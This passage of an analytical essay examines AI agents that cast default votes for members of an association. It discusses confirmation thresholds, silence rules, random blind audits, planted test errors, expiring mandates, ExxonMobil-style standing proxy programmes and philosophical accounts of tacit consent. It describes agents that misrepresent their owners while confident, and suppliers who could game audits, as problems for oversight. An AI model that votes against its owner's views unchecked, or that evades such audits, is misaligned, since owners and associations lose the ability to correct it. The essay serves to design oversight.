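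Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were often more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was almost zero when the answer was attributed to the user but up to 60% when it was attributed to the model. An operator could therefore present the agent's intended vote to the model as someone else's suggestion before asking how likely that vote is to be right. It is not known whether this would work for preferences.

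Recognising uncertainty about a user's preference helps only if the agent then asks. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared how models respond when a user's preference is established, recently revised or uncertain. The models often chose the wrong kind of response for the situation, and users found those responses less acceptable. An operator could have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the confidence figure with the threshold and send the question when the figure is too low.

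But an agent that asks only when its confidence is below a threshold won't ask about mistakes it is confident in. If its confidence is above the threshold on 20 of Ana's 26 misvotes a year, its questions can prevent at most six, even if she answers every one. Habermolt's experience suggests this is a real danger, because its agents wrote their suspiciously similar opinions only in debates where they had judged that they knew enough about their owners.

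Errors in the votes that an agent casts without asking may also lean in one direction. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns researchers that keeping only a model's high-confidence answers can bias their results. If agents were wrongly confident mainly when they voted "no", people who were asked to confirm votes would correct more of the mistaken "yes" votes than the mistaken "no" votes, which would push the result further towards rejection.

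### Rules that voters write beforehand

Ana could decide in advance when her agent may act alone. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, people who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked fewer of an assistant's unwanted actions than people who reviewed every action. The size of the difference depends on which participants are included:

| Sample | People who set rules | Shortfall in unwanted actions blocked | 95% confidence interval |
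|---|---|---|---|
| First 94 participants | 16 | 25.0 points | 9.8 to 40.2 |
| All 113 participants | 35 | 20.1 points | 8.1 to 32.1 |

The smaller sample gives the cleaner comparison because Yan assigned everyone in it at random, whereas the 19 people added later all went into the rules group. But 16 people is a very small number. Both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The full sample also blocked 14.5 points less than a group for whom a model had screened the actions, though this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

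In the rules group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead. People approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. "Never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions, but also 11 that the task required.

Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier judgments. Before the simulated day began, they judged examples of what an assistant might do. Later, the assistant asked about 56 unwanted actions that matched an example the same person had marked "never", and people approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details. Yan counts an action as unwanted if the task didn't call for it, so a participant who willingly paid $12 for travel insurance may not have made a mistake.

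The instruction "ask me about property" is a much weaker safeguard for voters than "vote against any sale of the building". It only guarantees that the agent will ask Ana, who may then approve its vote. A firm instruction protects her from a persuasive notice or a careless tap, but it can't allow for a case she didn't foresee, such as a sale that would pay for a better building next door. She might give firm instructions on the few matters where she can't imagine changing her mind and have the agent ask her about the rest.

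The experiment can't show how many voters would answer those questions, because its participants had to respond before they could continue. The response rate r was therefore effectively 100%. If people ignored the questions, voting rules would do worse than the experiment suggests, unless the agent handled silence well. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This resembles a default vote with a very short override window, but a vote can't be reversed after the count.

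### When the owner doesn't answer

A silence rule sets what happens when the agent asks and gets no reply, and the choice of rule can change the result. The agent can either cast the vote it would have cast anyway or abstain, or the association can postpone the decision.

Suppose the agents ask all 100 members about the sale and 40 reply, 18 in favour and 22 against. The 60 who don't reply would have voted 35–25 in favour. Their agents get one vote in five wrong on each side, so the agents would vote 33–27 in favour.

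| Silence rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cast the agent's vote | 51–49 | The sale passes |
| Abstain | 18–22 | The sale fails |
| Postpone | None yet | The association keeps the building for now |

If all the members had voted themselves, the sale would have passed by 53–47. It also passes when the agents' votes are cast, but it wouldn't if one more supporter were recorded as an opponent. Inattentive members' votes still count, but the agents decide how to cast them. Influence therefore passes to whoever designs the agents or supplies their information.

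Abstention gives that influence to the members who reply. Each of them has 2.5% of the votes instead of 1%, and their majority against the sale prevails although most members favour it. Postponement helps whichever side prefers things as they are. If the association waited for a certain number of answers, opponents of the sale could keep the building by not replying. Postponement also only delays the choice of a silence rule, because the association must eventually decide what to do about members who never answer. It makes most sense when waiting does little harm, which wouldn't be true of a leaking roof.

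For Ana, casting a doubtful vote is usually better than abstaining. If a vote for the side she favours counts as +1, a vote for the other side as −1 and an abstention as 0, an agent that is wrong with probability p casts a vote worth 1 − 2p to her on average. This is positive whenever the agent is right more than half the time. But she may mind a wrong vote in her name more than a missing one. If she thinks a wrong vote is three times as bad as a correct vote is good, the agent should abstain once p exceeds 25%.

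If the agent abstains when Ana doesn't reply, asking her can leave her worse off. Suppose p is 20%, and Ana replies half the time and always correctly. If the agent votes without asking, its vote is worth 0.6 to her. If it asks, she gets her own vote half the time and no vote otherwise, which is worth 0.5. If the agent asked but still voted when she didn't reply, the value would rise to 0.8. An agent that abstains on silence should therefore ask only when the chance of a reply is greater than 1 − 2p.

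Abstention may also remove more of some groups' votes than others'. If agents predict some groups better than others, as the models tested in Brazil did, well-calibrated agents will ask the less predictable groups more questions. If agents asked about 40% of one group's votes and 20% of another's, and half of each group's questions went unanswered, the groups would lose 20% and 10% of their votes. This would shift power towards people who are easier to predict, even if each decision to ask was sensible.

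*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) is more favourable to abstention. In its mathematical model, agents learn how competent they are and vote only when confident, which under certain conditions limits the chance that the group reaches a wrong answer. The argument suits questions of fact, where the agents who still vote are more reliable. But an agent's doubt about what Ana prefers is no reason to give her preference less weight.

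### Who should set the threshold

A company that supplies voting agents has reasons to make them rarely ask owners for confirmation. Owners may leave if the questions tire them, but the company loses nothing when a vote goes wrong and nobody notices. In the formula, the company bears much of k and almost none of L.

Many people seem to want fewer interruptions. In a survey after Chan and colleagues' experiment, 52% of participants named less decision fatigue as a benefit of digital twins. But 42% preferred to monitor the twin's decisions, and only 6% fully trusted it. One confirmation threshold won't suit everyone, so owners should be able to change theirs.

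Most owners would probably leave the threshold where the company set it, for the same reasons people keep other defaults. The association should therefore set a minimum that owners can raise but companies can't lower. The minimum should name the decisions an agent must ask about, such as selling property or changing the voting rules, because a company could meet a required number of questions by asking about trivial ones. The committee that proposes a sale may also prefer members not to look too closely, so the members should approve this minimum in a vote they cast in person.

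The association would also need figures on the votes that agents cast without asking, including how often owners would have voted differently. A company that calculated these figures itself could make its threshold look safe by testing mostly easy votes. Gudiño-Rosero argues that people should control the models, code and data behind their agents, and do more than give final approval. Members who ran their own agents would not be affected by the company's incentives, but few would have the skill or time, and the rest would still depend on the minimum.

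## Random audits, scheduled reviews and expiring mandates

A confirmation threshold can't catch the mistakes an agent makes with confidence, and few owners will look for them. An association can find some of these mistakes by checking votes at random. It can also have owners review their agents at fixed intervals, or end each standing mandate on a set date unless the owner renews it.

### How a random audit works

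The audit begins after the agents have voted but before the override window closes. The agents first enter their votes in a sealed record, so no company can improve a vote after learning that someone will check it. The auditor then draws votes at random from the record. Suppose the auditor draws Ana's vote on the building. In a blind check, she receives the proposal and the papers her agent had, and gives her own answer before seeing the agent's. The auditor estimates the misvote rate as the share of checks in which the two answers differ.

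If Ana's answer differs from the default vote, her answer should replace it. Otherwise the association would knowingly count a vote she rejects. If the auditor asked her after the count, her answer would have no effect, and knowing the result might influence it.

Members also need to agree before the audit on how they will respond to its result. They might decide that if more than 6% of the checked votes are wrong, agents must ask before voting on anything but routine business until a later audit finds a lower error rate. If members wait until they know the result, the company can argue that the sample was unusual, and a committee that liked the agents' votes may readily agree.

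Habermolt's weekly email differs from a random audit because a model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. This may find more mistakes per question, but it can't show how common mistakes are. A random audit can estimate that, although most of its questions are about correct votes.

### One agent or all of them

If an agent gets a share e of its votes wrong, the chance that n independent checks find at least one misvote is

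1 − (1 − e)^n

If an agent miscasts 5% of its votes, checking ten at random gives about a 40% chance of finding a misvote, and a 95% chance requires 59 checks. Ana's agent casts 520 votes a year, so completing 59 checks in a year would mean reviewing slightly more than one vote a week, which is a lot of reading for someone who wanted an agent to save her time. In an organisation that votes 20 times a year, 59 checks would take almost three years even if every vote were checked, and the model would probably have been replaced by then.

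A clean record over a few checks is weak evidence that an agent votes accurately. An agent that gets 26% of its votes wrong still has about a 5% chance of passing ten checks without a mistake. Suspending every agent with a misvote in its ten checks would also work poorly, because the association would suspend 40% of the agents with a 5% misvote rate and miss 35% of those with a 10% rate.

Combining the checks of many owners works much better. If a thousand voters each check three votes and 5% of the 3,000 votes are wrong, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

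1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 3,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

With the same three checks each, about 86% of the agents would show no mistakes. The audit would therefore measure the whole system fairly precisely but provide very little information about Ana's agent.

Ana's association has only 100 members, so three checks per member would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With a limit of 6%, agents with a true misvote rate of 5% would fail about one audit in six, and agents with a true rate of 7% would pass more than one in four. A small association would get more reliable results by combining several rounds of checks or sharing an audit with other associations that use the same agents.

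The 0.8-point margin is too narrow because it assumes the checks are independent. Three checks on one agent may all reflect the same misunderstanding of its owner, and checks on one proposal may all reflect the same misleading sentence. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of checks in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 3,000 checks cover only ten proposals and the correlation within each proposal is 0.05, the margin grows to 3.1 points. With the same correlation but 500 proposals and six checks on each, the margin is about 0.9 points.

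Spreading the checks out, however, leaves only six on the sale of the building, so the audit could show that the agents are usually right but miss the one proposal they all misread. An important vote in a large electorate would need its own sample. The auditor should also report how many supporters and how many opponents the agents misrecorded, because errors concentrated on one side distort a result far more than errors that cancel out.

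When all the agents share a model, one update can change them all at once. An audit may therefore measure this quarter's misvote rate accurately and still be a poor guide to next quarter's, however large the sample.

### What can distort the estimate

Many owners won't answer an audit. Suppose 40% do, and their agents got 5% of the checked votes wrong. Leaving sampling error aside, the true misvote rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2%, if the other owners' agents were always right, to 62%, if they were always wrong. Neither extreme is realistic, but 5% is probably too low, because owners who answer audits have probably told their agents more about themselves than other owners have.

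Sending out more checks doesn't solve this, and replacing the people who didn't answer with volunteers makes it worse. The auditor would learn more by telephoning a small random sample of those who didn't answer, or by paying them for their time.

A mismatch isn't always the agent's fault. If Ana has changed her mind since her agent last learned her views, its vote is still a misvote, but the agent needs newer information rather than a better design. Ana may also misread the proposal and give an answer that doesn't reflect her views. If owners make this mistake in 5% of checks and agents get 5% of votes wrong, about 9.5% of checks will show a mismatch, nearly twice the true misvote rate.

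The auditor can measure this noise by asking some owners the same question again a few weeks later. If owners independently make mistakes in 5% of their answers, their two answers will differ in about 9.5% of cases. An agent with a 9.5% mismatch rate would then be no less reliable than asking Ana a second time. This comparison makes agents look worse than they are if owners remember their first answer, and better than they are if opinions change between the two questions.

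Ballot secrecy is harder to protect, because someone has to compare Ana's answer with her agent's vote. Her own phone could do this and report only whether they match, but anyone who knew how her agent had voted could work out her opinion from the report. One solution is for the phone to reverse its report at random a quarter of the time, a version of what survey researchers call randomised response. A reported mismatch would then prove little about Ana. If a share x of all reports are mismatches, the auditor can calculate the misvote rate as (x − 0.25) / 0.5. However, the margin of error for 3,000 checks rises from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, so the auditor would need about 17 times as many checks for the same precision.

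The association should choose and pay the auditor. A company that audits its own agents can pick easy proposals, word the questions in its agents' favour or dismiss unfavourable answers as the owner's mistakes. The company shouldn't make the random draw either. Members could base the draw on numbers from a public lottery, which neither the company nor the auditor controls.

### Planted mistakes

An audit estimates how often agents are wrong, but it doesn't show whether owners would have noticed. To test that, an operator could send some owners notices that deliberately report a wrong vote and count how many object. If 30 of 200 do, the correction rate for such mistakes is about 15%, plus or minus five percentage points. The operator could combine this with the override rate to estimate the misvote rate a second way and compare the result with the audit's.

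A planted mistake has to be one the owner would recognise as wrong. A gun in a suitcase is a threat no matter who screens the bag, but a vote for the sale is wrong only for members who oppose it. The operator would therefore need the owner's answer from an earlier blind check. This makes the test easier than many real cases, because she may remember an answer that she wouldn't have in those cases.

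Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and a message then explains that the image was artificial. The images are used to measure performance, and they are also meant to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often.

The evidence that they sustain attention is mixed. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues' bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but produced more false alarms. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, studied screeners' responses to inserted images at an Australian airport. Screeners missed more of the images as a shift went on, at least when bags were arriving quickly, so the images evidently didn't keep attention steady on their own. Attention might have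 fallen further without them, but showing that would require a comparison with screeners who saw none.

A false ballot item also causes problems that a false X-ray image doesn't. The screener agreed to such tests when she took the job, she learns within seconds that the image was false, and the passenger's bag is unaffected. If Ana receives a false notice that her agent voted to sell the building, she may call her neighbours before anyone corrects it. If she doesn't spot the mistake, the notice may change her opinion, as false survey answers did in the choice-blindness experiments. Once members know about the tests, some will dismiss a real and alarming notice as a test.

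An operator caught reporting a wrong vote could also claim that it had planted the mistake as a test. To prevent this, an independent body would have to hold a sealed list of the tests. The operator would also have to keep planted votes out of the count.

A safer exercise could give Ana ten past votes to review each quarter and tell her that they are old and that some contain planted mistakes. She would probably be more careful than usual, so the exercise would overstate how many mistakes she catches in ordinary notices. It could still give her practice and feedback without deceiving her about a live decision.

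### Reminders, renewals and required choice

Audits are for checking the agent's votes, and scheduled reviews are for checking whether the owner still wants the agent to vote for her at all. The most important part of a review's design is what happens if she doesn't respond. If the review is only a reminder, the mandate continues. A fixed-term mandate can either renew for another term unless she cancels it, or expire unless she renews it.

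Suppose that of 1,000 people with agents, 800 want to keep them and 200 would rather stop, but only 30% of each group respond to the message.

| Arrangement | Unwanted mandates that continue | Wanted mandates that end |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 140 | 0 |
| Renewal unless cancelled | 140 | 0 |
| Expiry unless renewed | 0 | 560 |

Expiry does less harm only if keeping an unwanted mandate is more than four times as bad as losing a wanted one. Better publicity doesn't change that ratio if both groups respond more, because the 560 wanted mandates lost and the 140 unwanted ones kept fall in the same proportion. The ratio would change if people who valued their agents were quicker to respond. A reminder and an automatic renewal give the same result here, but a fixed term gives the association a regular occasion to change the terms or require a new audit.

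Another possibility is to have no default and require an answer. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a company that required new employees to state on a form whether they wanted to join its 401(k) pension plan. The company later dropped the requirement, and employees then stayed out unless they enrolled themselves. Three months after being hired, 69% of those who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired after the change. The later group took about 30 months to reach the pattern of saving that the required choice produced in three.

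The study compared people hired in different years and was not a randomised experiment, but a gap of 28 points is hard to explain by a change in the kind of people the company hired. It suggests that many of those who hadn't enrolled were putting off the decision and had no objection to saving. In Carroll and colleagues' model, required choice works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. A default is better when people don't understand the choice well enough to make it themselves.

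Both conditions apply to voting agents. Members differ in how much they want to delegate, and many will put off deciding, so an association could reasonably require each new member to choose whether to have an agent and on which subjects. Members can answer that question, which concerns their own time and trust, better than a question about drainage contracts. But an association has less power over long-standing members than an employer has over new employees, who can be required to fill in a form when they start. The association could require members to choose before entering its website, but it would still need a rule for people who never log in.

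Subscriptions, like mandates with no expiry date, continue until someone cancels them. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) examined ten popular services using data from a large payment card network. When a customer's card expires or a bank replaces it, she may have to enter the new number to keep a subscription. Cancellations rose sharply at those moments. The paper estimates that inattention increased sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

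The spike in cancellations shows that many people had been paying for something they didn't value enough to renew, but some of those who lapsed may have meant to enter the new card and forgotten. An expiring voting mandate would have the same ambiguity. If 60% of members let theirs lapse, the association couldn't conclude that 60% had lost faith in their agents.

### The American limit on lasting proxies

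American shareholder law has long made voting mandates expire. A shareholder who won't attend a company's meeting can sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to vote her shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements as to proxy*, a proxy can cover only one meeting, and if that is an annual meeting, it must be the next one. The company has to ask her again each year, with a form that lists every proposal separately. If she does nothing, the company can't vote her shares.

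Most small shareholders don't vote. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Staff Grants Broad Relief For Board-Aligned Retail Shareholder Voting Programs* (2026) reports that retail investors voted only 28% of their shares in the 2025 season, while institutions voted 76.6%. The one-meeting limit is only part of the reason, since a small holder's vote hardly ever changes the outcome. But institutions can use services that let them authorise votes in advance, and retail investors had nothing comparable for most matters.

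In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, told ExxonMobil that they wouldn't recommend enforcing the one-meeting limit against the company's standing instruction to vote with the board. The rule stayed in place, and the exemption covered only the programme ExxonMobil had described. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* explains that an instruction lasts until the shareholder opts out. ExxonMobil reminds shareholders of the instruction instead of letting it expire.

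Computershare, a firm that runs shareholder records, explains that companies copying the programme must send the yearly reminder when they aren't soliciting votes for the annual meeting. This presumably stops the reminder from doubling as campaign material. But it also means that the shareholder has no proposals in front of her when she reads it, so she can reconsider her mandate but can't notice a vote she dislikes. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* describes a useful additional reminder, sent before a contested board election or a major transaction to holders who chose to follow the board on all matters.

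A lasting mandate can cover a proposal that the board approves only after shareholders have given their instructions. In a May 2026 vote, ExxonMobil's board asked shareholders to approve moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Wilson (2026), in *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*, points out that holders who had chosen "all matters" would vote for the move automatically unless they stepped in. More than 100,000 people had enrolled in the programme by 1 March, nine days before the board approved the move.

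Wilson's firm sells voting research to institutional investors, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the dates support the objection. The same objection applies to any mandate given before the proposals exist, and critics have raised it in general terms. Mondaq's *SEC Gives The Greenlight To Retail Investor Voting Programs* reports their complaint that the programme in practice makes investors decide before they receive the company's explanation of the vote. An AI agent at least tries to judge each new proposal by what it knows about its owner. Without the programme, though, most of these shareholders probably wouldn't have studied the move to Texas or voted on it, since holders of 75% of ExxonMobil's retail shares hadn't voted at the 2025 meeting.

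At the same meeting, a proposal to add options that didn't follow the board won 23.5% of the votes cast. ExxonMobil's board opposed it, so enrolled holders who didn't override will have automatically voted to keep their own default unchanged. They held only about 3% of the shares, too few to change the result. But if most members of an association had agents, default votes could decide how long default voting stays in force, so members should vote on those rules themselves.

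Other opponents have tried to end the programme. As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025) announced a request that the SEC withdraw its relief, and a police pension fund in Florida sued the company and its directors. By late October 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of the lawsuit.

The SEC's staff have meanwhile gone further. On 29 September 2026 they gave Tesla similar relief and allowed any company with the same kind of programme to rely on it. Two details weaken the occasions on which a mandate might naturally end:

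- An instruction can survive the sale of all a holder's shares and apply again if she later buys more, according to Mondaq's *Division Of Corporation Finance Issues Another Retail Voting Program No-Action Letter*. Someone who returns after five years could have votes cast under an instruction she has forgotten.
- Cancelling affects only meetings for which the company hasn't yet filed its final proxy statement, the document that explains the proposals. A holder who reads the statement, objects to a proposal and cancels her instruction hasn't stopped the coming vote. She has to override it as well.

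The second is a real case of the confusion over withdrawal described at the start.

Boards have an interest in mandates that don't lapse. Goldman Sachs received relief for its programme a day before Tesla. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that about a third of the votes cast at the bank the year before had opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and that holders of about a quarter of the shares hadn't voted. One investor quoted by Hunter would prefer standing instructions based on each shareholder's priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay, which would be close to an AI agent's mandate. Under SEC guidance issued on 8 October, companies needn't offer such alternatives, although a programme may, with some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

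The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes letting companies use the proxies they hold to vote at their own discretion on more of the proposals left out of their materials, unless a shareholder opts out. Here too, companies would have more authority than before over the votes of shareholders who give no instructions.

None of this yet shows how lasting mandates affect participation over time. Companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season, and Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* reports that Tesla's instructions won't apply until after its meeting on 3 December.

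### Delegations that lapse on blockchains

On the Internet Computer, a blockchain developed by the DFINITY Foundation, holders lock their tokens in accounts called neurons, which earn rewards for voting. A neuron can vote directly or follow the votes of others. Some neurons started with a preset choice of whom to follow, and their owners never changed it.

Owners now have to act about once every six months to keep their voting power, by voting directly, choosing whom to follow or confirming an earlier choice. If they don't, their neuron's voting power shrinks to zero over about a month, and the neuron loses its rewards too. According to lara's (2024) progress updates on the project's forum, every neuron's timer started on 1 September 2024, whatever its owner had done before.

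The gradual reduction is sensible because an owner may notice her rewards falling before she loses her vote entirely. Ana would get no such warning, since she earns nothing from her association's votes. The rewards also make expiry more likely to work on the Internet Computer, because owners lose money when their voting power lapses. If many let it lapse anyway, an association without rewards could expect a larger share of its members to do the same.

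A participant in the forum discussion *Periodic confirmation* objected that casting a vote isn't the same as confirming a delegate. An owner who votes once on a subject she cares about restarts the timer without reviewing whom she follows on everything else. An AI agent's mandate could easily have the same flaw. If Ana overrode one vote because her agent had got it wrong, the association could treat the override as renewing the agent's mandate.

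The same participant worried that removing inactive voting power would make a takeover easier. The arithmetic supports this. If neurons with 60% of the voting power lapsed, someone with slightly more than 20% of the original total would control a majority of what remained. But inactive neurons offer little protection if they all follow one delegate, because whoever controls that delegate already controls their votes.

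A user in *Periodic Followee Confirmation Follow-Up* suggested letting each owner choose how long to trust a delegate, including indefinitely. This respects the wishes of owners who have thought about it. But the owners least likely to check on a delegate may also be the most likely to choose "indefinitely", and those who never choose will get the designer's default. An association could, for example, let members choose any term up to two years, so that everyone eventually has to decide again whether to trust their delegate.

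Mandates can also expire by accident. Sky's *Protocol Participants* describes how Sky, a blockchain organisation formerly called MakerDAO, replaced the software that holds delegated votes, so delegators had to delegate again. The guide gives delegates a message headed "Action required" to send to their supporters, and recommends a link with the delegate's new address already filled in. This makes renewal easy, but it isn't much of a review, because the reminder comes from the delegate who wants to keep the votes and the form names only that delegate.

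Lara's update came before any neuron could have lapsed, and Sky's guide gives instructions rather than results, so neither shows how expiry affected participation. Turnout percentages can mislead anyone trying to measure that effect. Suppose owners with 300 units of voting power vote directly, 500 units follow a delegate and 200 don't vote, which makes turnout 80%. After expiry, 350 of the following units and all 200 of the non-voting ones lapse. If the organisation leaves lapsed units out of the total, turnout rises to 100%, although only 450 units vote instead of 800 and nobody new has started voting. The number of people voting directly before and after expiry would be a much better measure.

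### What expiry and review cost

Expiring mandates most affect people who are busy, ill or uncomfortable with forms, and these are some of the people an agent could help most. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of Ana's association have young children, and 45 of them want to sell the building. The other 40 are retired, and 10 of them want to sell. If every agent votes correctly, the sale passes by 55–45. Now suppose all the mandates expire, and 40% of the parents and 70% of the retired members renew theirs. If renewal is unrelated to people's views within each group, the remaining agents vote 27–25 against the sale. The result changes because the retired members had more time to renew, even though every agent still votes correctly.

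If every mandate expires on the same day, a committee could schedule a contested vote for the following week. Staggered expiry dates would prevent this. After a mandate lapses, the owner's agent could keep voting on routine business for two more months while asking her about everything else, or it could continue to recommend votes without casting them.

Requiring owners to renew a mandate isn't enough if they can do it by clicking a button. Users of Claude Code approved more than 90% of permission requests, and owners probably wouldn't read "Renew your voting agent for another year?" any more carefully. Showing them a list of all 520 votes from the past year wouldn't help, because few would read it.

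A more useful review would combine renewal with an audit. Ana could say how she would have voted on five proposals drawn at random from the past year, then see how her agent voted on each and decide whether to keep the agent. This is a weak test of her own agent, because at a 5% misvote rate, five proposals have only a 23% chance of revealing a mistake. But the association could combine everyone's answers to estimate the misvote rate for the whole system, and show Ana that figure alongside her own five results. The audit must use proposals whose outcomes she is unlikely to remember, or hindsight may affect her answers.

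A change to the agent is sometimes a better trigger for review than a scheduled date. If a company replaces the model behind a voting agent, a voter's past experience with that agent may no longer indicate how it will vote. The new model should at least have to pass a blind audit before it takes over existing mandates. Otherwise the company could change how thousands of people vote without any of them making a decision.

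### How far a correction should reach

When Ana does find a misvote, its cause may have affected other votes. For example, her agent may wrongly believe that she cares more about low fees than about the workshop. Habermolt's users themselves have to find and fix any older contributions based on such a belief.

Applying one correction to later votes makes a large difference. Suppose the same mistaken belief would spoil eight of Ana's votes in a row, and she has a 7.6% chance of catching each, the invented correction rate used earlier. She corrects an average of 0.6 of the eight if each catch repairs only that vote, and 2.3 if the first catch also fixes all the later ones. This assumes that the agent draws the right lesson. Ana might override a fee cut because it would close the workshop, and the agent might conclude that she likes high fees. The agent should therefore show her how a new rule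 would change a few other votes before applying it widely.

Votes whose override windows are still open should be treated the same way. The agent could list those that depended on the mistaken belief and ask Ana to confirm or change them together. To allow this, Low and colleagues propose storing an agent's memory in separate pieces, so that its owner can trace each contribution to the information behind it. That would clearly improve on one long text file, although a language model may cite pieces it didn't rely on.

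Counted votes are different because other people have acted on the result. If the association has sold the building, the buyer can't be expected to return it whenever a member discovers a misvote. Members who regret the sale could also blame their agents for votes they had been happy with at the time. Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether the agent made a mistake or they changed their minds. The agent could use the answer to decide how to treat the correction, but after a close vote the answer is weak evidence for reopening the result. People have a reason to say the agent made a mistake, and they may misremember what they thought.

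Blind checks completed before the count would be better evidence. If they showed that misvotes had probably reversed the result, the association could suspend the sale and hold a new vote in which members voted for themselves. It would have to decide in advance what evidence it would require, set a short deadline, and sign the contract only after that deadline had passed.

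## Whether silence counts as consent

Suppose the association sells the building, and Ana learns a week later that her agent voted for the sale. She complains, and the committee replies that the vote was hers because she authorised the agent and had 48 hours to change its vote but did not. Anyone who thinks a right to override makes default votes legitimate relies on some version of this argument. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform with human delegates, lets a member's direct vote always override the delegate's. It describes the delegate as a fallback who votes only if the member chooses not to.

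A member who never saw the proposal hasn't chosen anything, so whether Ana's silence counts as consent depends on why she did nothing. The committee's records don't show why.

### When silence is an answer

Philosophers have mostly discussed silent consent to government, because John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government's rule by owning land in its territory or even travelling on its roads. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects Locke's view but accepts that silence can be real consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board moves the next meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change as fully as if they had said "aye".

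Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count:

| Condition | A default vote that fails it |
|---|---|
| The person knows what is happening and that it calls for her consent | Ana never opens the notice |
| She has a reasonable time to object and knows how | The agent votes a minute before the count |
| She knows when that time ends | The notice gives no closing time |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | She must build software on her own computer first, like Solana's delegators |
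| Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for her | Her employer supplies the agent and dismisses anyone who overrides it |

A competent designer can usually meet the last four of Simmons's conditions, but the first depends on what Ana does. In the invented five-step example, 924 of 1,000 misvotes stayed in the count. Of their owners, 760 never looked at a notice, 120 looked but saw nothing wrong, 8 tried to override and ran out of time, and 36 recognised the mistake and let it stand. The silence of those 36 meets the conditions. The 120 are a harder case, since they knew how their agents had voted but didn't realise they disagreed with those votes. The 760 who never looked didn't consent by staying silent, and the 8 who ran out of time were objecting.

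The fourth condition is easier to meet than it should be because it covers the effort of objecting, which may be one click, but not the effort of finding out whether one has an objection. Ana would need more than 17 hours a year to check all 520 of her agent's votes at two minutes a notice, whereas a board member who is listening to the chairman learns about the new meeting without extra effort.

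### Agreeing in advance

The committee could reply that Ana settled the matter when she signed up, because the mandate says that her silence will count as agreement. Simmons allows for this, since his conditions needn't hold if a person confirms that she means her silence as consent. He adds that such confirmations are rare between citizens and governments, but a sign-up form for voting agents could ask every owner for one.

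Replying to Simmons in *Unintentional Consent*, Edward imagines a board member who is daydreaming and misses the chairman's announcement of a meeting. The others might well tell him that he consented by not objecting and now has to attend. Edward sees no good argument that they would be wrong, since the man was responsible for not listening. He also describes a contract under which board members agree that silence after a clear proposal will count as consent, whatever they intend at the time.

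Ana's mandate looks much like that contract, but she has a better excuse than the daydreamer, whose job was to listen. She got an agent so that she wouldn't have to follow every proposal, and it would be strange for a company to sell her that relief and then blame her for not paying attention. She would bear more responsibility if she had ignored a rare message headed "Your agent is about to vote to sell the building".

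Edward also allows for the view that unintended silence can create some obligations but can't subject a person to a government's authority, because that may be too serious to happen by accident. His argument therefore most strongly supports default votes on small matters, such as the cleaning contract.

The reach of a general mandate is also unclear. Edward treats someone who signs a contract without reading the small print as having consented to what it specifies. But a voting mandate specifies no particular vote, because the proposals don't exist yet. ExxonMobil's shareholders, for example, chose to follow the board on "all matters" before it approved the move to Texas. Ana might reasonably have expected an agent for association business to vote on fees and repairs, but she may not have expected it to help sell the association's only building. A list of subjects on which the agent must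 ask her first would settle many of these cases, because she would then decide each one herself.

Even a clearly worded mandate also has limits. According to Simmons's encyclopedia entry *Forms and conditions* (1998), binding consent must be free of undue influence and unfair bargaining advantage, and its content must be acceptable. A person can't bind herself to slavery, for instance. A mandate that Ana can withdraw at any time doesn't bind her in that way. But if a landlord required tenants to accept its voting agent before they could rent a flat, their signatures would be weak evidence of binding consent.

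### What consent would and wouldn't establish

Even if Ana's silence was consent, she may not have wanted the building sold. Simmons distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, and only the act creates obligations. A person can agree to something she dislikes and still be bound by it. The committee could therefore hold Ana to the result but couldn't tell the tenants that she supports the sale.

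This matters more for a vote than for a meeting date, because people count votes partly to find out what the voters want. If half of the votes for the sale went against what their owners wanted, even though every owner had validly consented, the association would be bound by a decision that most members opposed.

Defending the agent's vote because it predicted Ana's view is different from claiming that she consented, and it depends on the agent's accuracy. Simmons separates acts that express consent from acts that only suggest a person would have consented if asked. The agent's prediction is evidence only that Ana would have consented. If agents are very accurate, the count will reflect members' views whether or not silence is consent. Consent may give members a reason to accept the result even when agents are often wrong, but it doesn't correct the wrong votes.

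### The comparison with elected representatives

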